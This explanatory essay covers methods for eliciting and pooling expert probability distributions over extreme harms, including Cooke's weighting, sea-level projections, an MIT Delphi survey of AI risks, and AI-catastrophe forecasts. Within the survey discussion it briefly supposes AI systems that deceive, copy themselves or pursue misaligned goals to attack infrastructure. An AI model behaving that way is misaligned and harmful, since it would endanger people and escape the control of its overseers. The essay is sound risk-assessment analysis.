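About three in four experts fail Cooke's accuracy test at the usual 5% level, which a perfectly accurate expert would fail one time in twenty. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reports that 140 of 530 experts passed, in 49 studies with 580 seed questions. Some of the failures must come from estimates that were consistently too high or too low, so the failure rate doesn't measure overconfidence alone. But overly narrow ranges are a familiar problem even in exact sciences. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites historical estimates of the speed of light, the mass of the electron and Avogadro's number as examples.

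Asking for the bounds first doesn't fix this. Bamber and colleagues sent their ice-sheet experts sample questions with blanks for the 5% and 95% values before the median, and 12 of the 20 experts whose answers they scored still had an accuracy below 0.01. There was no comparison group, so the order may still have helped a little.

If most experts are poorly calibrated and a few are not, giving the good ones more weight should help, unless their good scores were luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If differences in scores were due to luck, the shuffled panels would look like the real ones. But the best experts in the real panels scored better, and the scores were more spread out, than chance could plausibly produce.

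The harder test is whether the weights work on new questions. The questions of interest rarely get answers, so researchers use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two, and researchers average the results over all 45. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49.

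"Beat" here means a higher product of accuracy and informativeness. The average accuracy score on new questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but the product was higher because the performance-weighted distributions were much more concentrated. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since 0.43 is close to the 0.5 that a perfectly accurate expert would average, and for many purposes it probably is. It's less clearly good for anyone who cares about the worst outcomes. With ten seed questions, an accurate expert would have, on average, only half a true answer fall above their 95% quantile, so the test reveals little about who judges tails well, and concentrating the distribution could give the worst outcomes too little probability.

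The evidence also comes largely from the method's inventor. Earlier checks by other researchers, which Colson and Cooke review, had mixed results. Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke argue that these checks were biased against performance weighting because they removed one question at a time.

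### The ice sheets

The 2019 ice-sheet study shows what a full elicitation involves and what happens when it produces an alarming tail. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea level. Computer models handle them poorly, partly because the satellite record covered only about 25 years and partly because some of the processes that could make the ice sheets collapse are not well understood. Bamber and colleagues therefore asked ice-sheet experts for their estimates.

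They chose active researchers with a mix of ages and specialisms and held two two-day workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. Another nine had declined or couldn't come. The experts could discuss what the questions meant but answered privately, which took each six to eight hours. The main questions covered three processes (snow accumulation, surface runoff, and ice discharge into the sea) on three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica), for two levels of warming and four dates, making 72 quantities with three quantiles each. The experts also answered 16 seed questions. On the second day they saw provisional results and could change their answers, but few did.

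The analysts removed two experts who had misunderstood the questions, and eight of the remaining 20 passed the accuracy cut-off of 0.01. Two of these eight together received 58% of the weight. In a version of the analysis that treated the processes as independent, weighting all 20 experts equally gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 81 cm by 2100 under 5 °C of warming, with a 95% quantile of 177 cm. Using only the two most accurate experts lowered the median to 51 cm and the 95% quantile to 130 cm.

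The processes are not independent, however, so the experts also had to estimate how likely their extremes were to occur together. For example, they were asked how likely runoff from Greenland is to exceed its 95% quantile if discharge does. The chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but the same heat could drive both. The answers have a large effect on the tail. For 2300, under 5 °C, adding the three ice sheets' separate 95% quantiles gives 12.1 metres, which would be right only if all three always reached their extremes together. Treating the ice sheets as independent gives 8.2 metres, and using the experts' judgements of dependence gives 9.7 metres.

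In the main results, for 5 °C of warming by 2100, the ice sheets' median contribution to sea-level rise was 0.51 metres and the 95% quantile was 1.78 metres. Adding the expansion of warmer water, mountain glaciers and water storage on land gave a median total rise of 1.11 metres, with a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres and a 1% chance of more than 3.29. The previous report of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had given only a "likely" range, from the 17% to the 83% quantile. Bamber and colleagues thought this could mislead planners, because the distributions were lopsided. For example, the 83% quantile of the ice-sheet contribution for 2200 was 2.5 metres, but the 95% quantile was 7.5.

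The tail also had a different main source from the middle. Greenland supplied about half of the average ice-sheet contribution by 2100, but in the worst tenth of outcomes its share fell to 30% and West Antarctica supplied about half. If researchers had asked only for best guesses, they would have identified Greenland as the main source.

The study got wide press coverage, including from the BBC and New Scientist, according to a list kept by the research project GlobalMass. The IPCC was more guarded, and its next assessment put projections based on structured expert judgement in a "low confidence" category, along with those that include the collapse of tall ice cliffs. It still drew a separate, wider range that includes both kinds of projection for one low-emissions scenario and one very high one. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports that the 83% quantile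 of that range is 1.61 metres by 2100 in the very high scenario.

Some critics doubt that anyone should attach probabilities to the tail. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections* points out that the conditions for good elicitation are hard to meet for poorly understood events that no one has observed, and cites an argument that experts' knowledge of sea level fits too many probability distributions to single out one. Bamber and colleagues themselves found that experts' uncertainty had grown since a similar exercise in 2012, despite six years of better models and data. They don't regard this as a failure, because learning how complicated a problem is can reasonably make people less sure.

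### Merging two probabilities

SHELF groups settle on one curve by discussion. The other protocols need a formula, and even for a single probability the formulas can disagree. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. The ordinary average is 20.5%. Another common method is to average the odds geometrically. The experts' odds are 1 to 99 and 40 to 60, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{99} \times \frac{40}{60}} \approx 0.082, \qquad \frac{0.082}{1 + 0.082} \approx 7.6\%$$

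The argument for the ordinary average is that if one of two experts is right and nobody can tell which, each has a 50% chance of being right, so the overall probability is halfway between their answers. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors this method.

The geometric mean has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled, a property statisticians call being externally Bayesian. Suppose both experts learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Under the geometric method, the pooled probability rises to 14.1% either way. Ordinary averaging gives 29.6% if the experts update separately and 34.0% if someone updates the pooled figure. The ordinary average can be defended here, because the evidence may also bear on which expert to trust, and fixed equal weights ignore that.

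For extreme harms, the geometric method's main drawback is its sensitivity to very small numbers. If the first expert said one in a million instead of 1%, the ordinary average would fall only from 20.5% to 20%, but the geometric figure would fall from 7.6% to under 0.1%. Few people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk by introspection, so it seems unwise to let that difference determine the group's answer.

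### Means and medians across bins

With whole distributions, the first thing to check is that the pooled figures still form a distribution. Means pass. If every expert's points add up to 100, so do the average points. Medians can fail, as they did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where the five medians added up to 75%. A small invented panel shows why:

| | No serious harm | Moderate harm | Extreme harm | Total |
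|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| Median of each bin | 5% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean of each bin | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The experts fall in a different order for each bin, so the medians need not add up to 100%. In this example, only one expert is confident about each bin, and the median leaves that expert's estimate out, so the total is too low. The total can also be too high. If three experts each split their points evenly between two of three bins, and each chooses a different pair, every bin's median is 50% and the total is 150%.

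Taking medians along the exceedance curve avoids this. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value. In the example, the three experts put the chance of at least moderate harm at 10%, 95% and 95%, so the median is 95%. They put the chance of extreme harm at 5%, 5% and 90%, so the median is 5%. The pooled distribution is therefore 5% for less than moderate harm, 90% for moderate harm and 5% for extreme harm, which adds up to 100%. However, this is the same as Expert 2's distribution and does not reflect Expert 3's 90% chance of extreme harm. Taking the mean would put the chance of extreme harm at 33.3%.

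The paper finds that medians are better calibrated than means when experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Cooke's figures suggest that this condition seldom holds. A median protects against one careless or extreme respondent, which matters in a large open survey. But it hides any view held by less than half the group, and early warnings about rare disasters tend to be minority views. If nine experts give extinction no chance and a tenth gives it 10%, the median is zero and the mean is 1%. Another useful property of the mean is that the expected loss of the averaged distribution equals the average of the experts' expected losses.

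### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Cooke and colleagues show that averaging experts' quantiles directly (all the 5% values, then all the medians, then all the 95% values) can misrepresent their views. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and covers values that both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead keeps both views and gives a distribution that spans 0 to 11.

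Here is the same problem on a scale of deaths. Expert D's median is 100 deaths, with a 95% quantile of 10,000. Expert E's median is 100,000, with a 95% quantile of 10 million. Both distributions are bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale.

| Pooled result | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Median | about 3,200 deaths | about 3,200 deaths |
| 95% quantile | about 3.6 million | about 320,000 |
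| Chance of at least 10 million deaths | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The medians agree, but the chance of ten million deaths differs by a factor of about twelve. Cooke gives the general reason. Averaging probabilities produces a distribution whose variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates, so disagreement widens it. If quantiles are averaged instead, the width depends only on the experts' own widths, so moving E's whole distribution up by a factor of a thousand would shift the pooled curve without widening it.

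The result of averaging quantiles also depends on whether deaths are measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale, while averaging probabilities gives the same answer on either. Averaging D's and E's numbers of deaths without taking logarithms would give a 95% quantile of about 5 million, sixteen times the figure in the table.

Lichtendahl and colleagues nevertheless make a case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a smaller variance, which can make for a better forecast. Taylor and Meng note that averaging probabilities tends to produce a distribution that is too spread out. If the experts are all well calibrated and differ only because each has seen slightly different evidence, a pool that widens with every disagreement will overstate the uncertainty.

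De Vries and van de Wal reworked the ice-sheet experts' answers from the 2012 exercise by averaging quantiles. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied by testing that method on seed questions from 33 studies, including the 2012 exercise. The quantile averages failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of them. In Cooke's larger set of 49 studies, they failed in 28, while equal-weight averages of probabilities failed in two. The benefit Lichtendahl and colleagues describe holds in theory, but expert panels seem to be overconfident too often for it to show up in practice.

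## What did 272 experts say when they spread probability over five levels of harm?

In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi survey to collect severity distributions for 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. AI Impacts had let respondents decide for themselves what "extremely bad" meant, but this survey gave them a page of definitions for "catastrophic". The definitions covered both human extinction and $100 billion in losses from fraud.

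### The panel and the question

The researchers sent 826 invitations to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and to colleagues those people suggested. Of those invited, 163 people (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk and governance. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, but about 79% were from North America or Europe, and only nine worked at companies building the most advanced models. Many are also among the paper's 188 authors. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis, according to the paper.

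The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was to occur between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The five levels had definitions in ten areas of harm, which also included damage to infrastructure, the environment, civil rights and privacy. Here are three of the ten:

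| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
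| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to the definitions MIT FutureTech published with the data. An outcome therefore counts as catastrophic if it is bad enough in at least one of the ten areas.

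### The results

With pragmatic mitigations, the average probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% for five risks. It was 12% each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5% for every risk.

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, plus AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones. Mean severity is an average of the level numbers, from 1 to 5. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

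| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
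| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

These percentages are averages of the experts' probabilities. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, the project's chart page, describes them as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", but each expert could spread probability over all five levels.

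Experts expected mitigations to lower mean severity for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 of a level. The probability of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had been high. This may mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them has already started, or that a high probability has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate these explanations. They also kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. As a result, experts may have imagined quite different policies.

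### How far the experts moved and disagreed

Delphi surveys are supposed to show which disagreements remain after people read each other's reasons. The paper describes how experts could revise their severity ratings but doesn't give figures for how much they did. In the comments, one expert reported revising the ratings for competitive dynamics after reading others' arguments that cutting corners on safety can lead to severe harm. Another stood by earlier estimates for overreliance on AI because lawyers had already filed AI-invented citations in court and a single case could easily cost $10,000. In later rounds, the survey software filled in each person's previous answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave answers unchanged, so stable answers would be weak evidence of settled opinion.

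The researchers counted ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them as a consensus when at least 90% were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. They set no consensus test for severity because they wanted to keep each expert's uncertainty instead of reducing it to one number.

The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Their overall severity scores cluster around "substantial", but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to assign to catastrophe. This disagreement was greater for risks with little track record, such as misalignment and power centralization, than for risks such as cybercrime.

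The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average, but they also give a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, an interval 9.5 percentage points wide with about 120 raters implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, there were probably many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones, which would make the average a poor guide to a typical expert's view.

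The experts disagreed partly about how AI will develop. One expected many narrow AI agents, each causing limited damage while pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement. This expert therefore spread probability more evenly across the levels than someone would who pictures one superintelligence that is either safe or catastrophic. Another expected that by 2030 AI agents would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought a misaligned system with that ability could attack critical infrastructure.

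### A tie that hides a difference

Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all have a mean severity of 3.49. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the researchers multiply each level's number by its probability and add the results:

$$\text{mean severity} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

For example, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from negligible to catastrophic, has a mean severity of 2.55.

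Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same expected level of harm, 3.49, but competitive dynamics has a lower probability of catastrophe (16.6% against 21.5%). Experts on competitive dynamics expected somewhat more harm short of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, the expected level is $(3.49 - 5 \times 0.166)/0.834 \approx 3.19$ for competitive dynamics and $(3.49 - 5 \times 0.215)/0.785 \approx 3.08$ for dangerous capabilities.

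They cancel only because the formula weights every step between levels equally. Moving 10 points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the mean by 0.1, and so does moving 10 points from "severe" to "catastrophic". But suppose typical losses are $1,000 for a negligible harm, $100,000 for a minor harm, $1 billion for a severe harm and $1 trillion for a catastrophic harm. The first move then adds about $10,000 to the expected loss, while the second adds about $100 billion, roughly ten million times as much.

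With the same typical losses, the catastrophic level contributes $215 billion to the expected loss from dangerous capabilities and $166 billion to the expected loss from competitive dynamics. The lower levels together add less than $1 billion to either. So the expected loss from dangerous capabilities is about 30% higher, even though the two risks have the same mean severity.

The mean is still useful for estimating what scale of harm to expect. Most of the financial levels are a hundredfold apart, so the mean is roughly an average order of magnitude. But someone who wants to reduce total harm should look mainly at the top level.

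The choice of measure also affects which risks get press coverage. False information is among the five most severe risks by mean severity, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment has a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%, but is not among the five. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the five as standing out for their higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the researchers had chosen them by mean severity.

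In a separate question, all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Dangerous capabilities was among the five most common choices, but competitive dynamics and false information were not. That fits the idea that people give the top level of harm more weight than it gets in mean severity, though the experts were also answering about risks outside their own fields.

The gap between 21.5% and 16.6% may partly reflect who happened to rate each risk. It is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two groups of raters as separate. Averaging can hide a real difference in the tail, but this survey doesn't firmly establish one between these two risks.

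### What counts as catastrophic

The top level starts at one million deaths and has no upper limit. Experts A and B from the earlier example would both have given it 10%, despite their ninefold disagreement about extinction, so these answers can't be used to calculate a probability of extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that their threshold is far lower than 800 million deaths, for which forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

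An outcome could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone, because losses of $100 billion were enough. Axios opened its article by turning the 21.5% into one-in-five odds that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". The article gives the full definition further down, but readers who stop at the first sentence will take the figure as a forecast of mass death. The panel's probability of a million deaths could be much lower than 21.5%.

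Several experts reasoned mainly in terms of money. Some spread the $100 billion over five years and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for catastrophe. One of them wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed it. Another noted that if a million software engineers on $100,000 salaries lost a year's work, that would count as a catastrophe, even if people on the whole were flourishing.

Those answers depend on adding up five years of losses. The question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur", which could mean the worst single event or the total. If it means the total, the bottom levels are almost useless, because a risk is negligible only if it costs less than $10,000 worldwide in five years. Some experts gave that level no points because the losses had already happened.

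The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. One expert asked where to put such a loss. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it after trying the survey on six experts, because some AI-related risks, including cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would make the task too demanding for too little gain in precision. But they could have closed the gap without adding a level by extending "severe" up to $100 billion.

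Even experts who gave the same number may have been thinking of different harms. Saeri and colleagues accept that some may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the harms listed at each level may not be equally bad. Authoritarian lock-in, for instance, might belong at the level with 100 million deaths instead of the one with one million. They used the best scale they could find, adapted from existing work on AI incidents, and recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one.

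The experts also had to decide what to compare AI with. One gave the example of a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then die waiting for transplants. If those patients couldn't have afforded a better test, it isn't obvious how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

The researchers asked about the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but left this risk out of their figures because the definitions fit it so poorly. All ten areas of harm were about people, property or the natural environment. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights, which many found difficult, and they warn against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the issue is unimportant.

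All this weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would count as "intolerable" in many other fields. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, made a similar comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The comparison is persuasive if the experts meant a million deaths, but much less so if a large part of the 10% stands for accumulated losses from fraud or unemployment, and we can't tell from the answers which it was. Saeri and colleagues do say that 10% is only a reference level, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

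The researchers also acknowledge that the panel may be more pessimistic than other people with relevant knowledge, because worried experts may have been more eager to sign up and each expert rated only their own specialties. They chose specialists over forecasters with good track records because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge, but they accept that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated.

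### Why the 24 probabilities don't add up

The study's classification assigns each documented risk to its most relevant category, but the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" overlaps with other categories by making those risks more likely. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a race between companies leads one of them to release a model that someone uses to attack a power grid, at least three of the 24 risks occur in a single event.

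Adding the probabilities would therefore count some catastrophes several times. Each of the 18 highest risks has an estimated probability of at least 10%, so their sum would be at least 180%. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures into one overall probability, and the paper says they never assessed the chance of at least one catastrophe.

The published figures barely constrain the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 21.5%, the same as for dangerous capabilities alone. If the risks were independent, 18 of them alone, at 10% each, would give $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. To narrow this range, the researchers would have had to also ask about the total harm from AI across all 24 risks.

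## What do forecasts at rising thresholds of harm show?

The MIT panel's experts filled in all five levels of harm at once. A forecaster can also build a severity distribution from separate yes-or-no questions with rising thresholds, such as whether AI will kill at least 1,000 people by 2040, or at least 10,000. Each answer is one point on the exceedance curve. The drop from one answer to the next is the probability that the harm falls between those two thresholds, so someone who answers 30% for 1,000 deaths and 20% for 10,000 is giving a 10% chance that the toll falls between them.

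As with any exceedance curve, the forecast probabilities must never rise as the threshold of harm rises, because a disaster that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. This holds only if the questions share a deadline, a cause and a way of counting harm.

One person answering all the questions can easily check their answers against this rule, but separate crowds can break it. On the prediction site Manifold, where users trade play money on future events, traders once put 55% on an AI disaster killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and 56% on one killing at least 10,000. In principle, other traders correct such mistakes because they can profit from them. If a correct bet pays 100, "yes" on the first question costs 55 and "no" on the second costs 44, so a trader who buys both spends 99 and gets back at least 100. But few people were trading on these questions, and a guaranteed profit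 of one unit of play money gives traders little reason to wait until 2029.

### Two thresholds in Wave 9

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about two very different amounts of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

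The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

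The higher threshold was a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2050. Experts also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

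| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the difference between the scenarios as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. One likely reason is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030. If AI is still an assistant then, it could hardly have killed 800 million people already, though a much more capable AI might follow.

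In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules. If they are right, the exceedance curve should fall steeply somewhere between the two thresholds, because events that cross the lower one make crossing the higher one less likely.

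Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts at the lower threshold. In the 2022 tournament, they had given a much lower probability of an AI catastrophe than AI experts did, 2.1% against 12%. The questions and the experts have changed since then, so the comparison is only suggestive, but superforecasters' curves may start higher than experts' and fall faster. If so, a survey with one threshold would make either group look more worried, depending on where the threshold was.

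### What could lie between the thresholds

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 16 million times the lower threshold of 50 deaths. The median experts' answers at these two thresholds barely constrain the probabilities for death tolls in between. For at least a million deaths, any probability from 2% to 62% is consistent with those answers. An expert who gave 2% would think AI will either kill fewer than a million people or kill at least 800 million. An expert who gave 62% would think any AI disaster that kills 50 people will go on to kill a million.

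To get a rough value in the middle, we can draw a straight line between the two points on a graph where each step along either axis is a multiplication by ten. The line is

$$P(N \ge n) = 0.62 \left(\frac{n}{50}\right)^{-0.207}$$

where $N$ is the number of deaths and the exponent makes the probability 2% at 800 million. Each tenfold rise in deaths then lowers the probability by about 38%. The line gives 33% for a thousand deaths, 13% for a hundred thousand and 8% for a million.

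Nobody asked the experts for the 8% figure, so it shouldn't be treated as their opinion. If we keep the logarithmic scale for deaths but draw the line against ordinary probabilities, the figure for a million deaths becomes 26%.

The damage clause is also a problem, because a software failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count toward the 62%. The probability of an event with at least 50 deaths could therefore be much lower. The limits of 2% and 62% still hold for a million deaths, since a disaster that large also meets the lower threshold. But the line should start below 62%, and we don't know how far below. If two thirds of the 62% came from events that met only the damage clause, the line would give about 5% for a million deaths. The questions also count deaths differently, since the lower threshold applies to a single event and the higher one to all deaths in a five-year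 period.

Extending the line suggests that it also has the wrong shape. At eight billion deaths, it gives 1.2%, or 62% of its value at 800 million. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast for extinction was only 25% of the median for catastrophe among AI experts, and 18% among superforecasters. If the true curve steepens steadily like this, it passes above the straight line in the middle, and 8% is too low.

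### Asking AI models instead

Fatigue limits how many thresholds a survey of human forecasters can include, but AI models don't get tired. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four AI models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), it uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

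AIRO asks about a global catastrophe from any cause, an AI-caused catastrophe, and AI-enabled human disempowerment, with deadlines from six months away to 2100. It also asks about intermediate thresholds for the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment. Deaths, illness or economic damage alone can be enough to cross a threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The resulting exceedance curve therefore measures harm in general, and an analyst can't read the chance of 100,000 deaths from it.

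For the AI catastrophe, the models' median on 10 September was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 figure is between the LEAP experts' 0.3% and their 1% for rapid progress. The later figures are higher than the experts' forecasts even for rapid progress. The models' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 19%, so AI accounts for about two thirds of the total. AI's share was also about two thirds in the LEAP experts' forecasts for rapid progress, but roughly 30% in their forecasts for slow progress. Perhaps the models assigned rapid progress a higher probability than the experts did a few months earlier.

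For 2050, the lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the other two models' forecasts must each have been at least 4.5%. So three forecasts were fairly close together and one was far lower. With so few models, replacing one could change the headline figure even if nothing in the world had changed.

AIRO also tests how the risk depends on near-term progress. The models first forecast the highest score that any AI would have on the capabilities index in March 2027. When each model then assumed faster progress, with a score at the 75% quantile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, going by the group's median. This effect is much smaller than the difference between LEAP's scenarios, but the change in assumptions is also much smaller.

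It isn't clear how much weight these forecasts deserve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds of questions. Agreement between models may also be weaker evidence than agreement between people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models to a single question about existential risk. The mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human experts' answers vary much more. Models learn from much of the same text, in which 10% is a familiar figure, so their agreement may partly reflect what people have already written.

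The institute's launch post contrasts LEAP's figures with a 25% chance of "human extinction" that it attributes to Dario Amodei. Amodei had not specified an outcome, so part of the contrast may come from comparing forecasts of different outcomes.

### Thresholds on Metaculus and Manifold

The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about harm from an AI malfunction before 2032. In late 2025, forecasters gave an 80% chance of an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance of one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Both forecasts appear on the page for an older question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. Any event that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one, so the forecasts imply a 40% chance that the worst malfunction reaches the lower threshold but not the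 higher one.

Manifold has a longer series, with eight death thresholds and no damage clause. Its market *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists the prices as of April 2025. Deaths from unrelated disasters aren't added together. The AI must have acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and a disaster doesn't count if the AI was correctly following an authorized person's orders.

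| Deaths from one AI disaster before 2040 | Probability | Chance of reaching the next threshold, given this one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | 77% |
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% | 81% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% | 86% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 72% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 89% |
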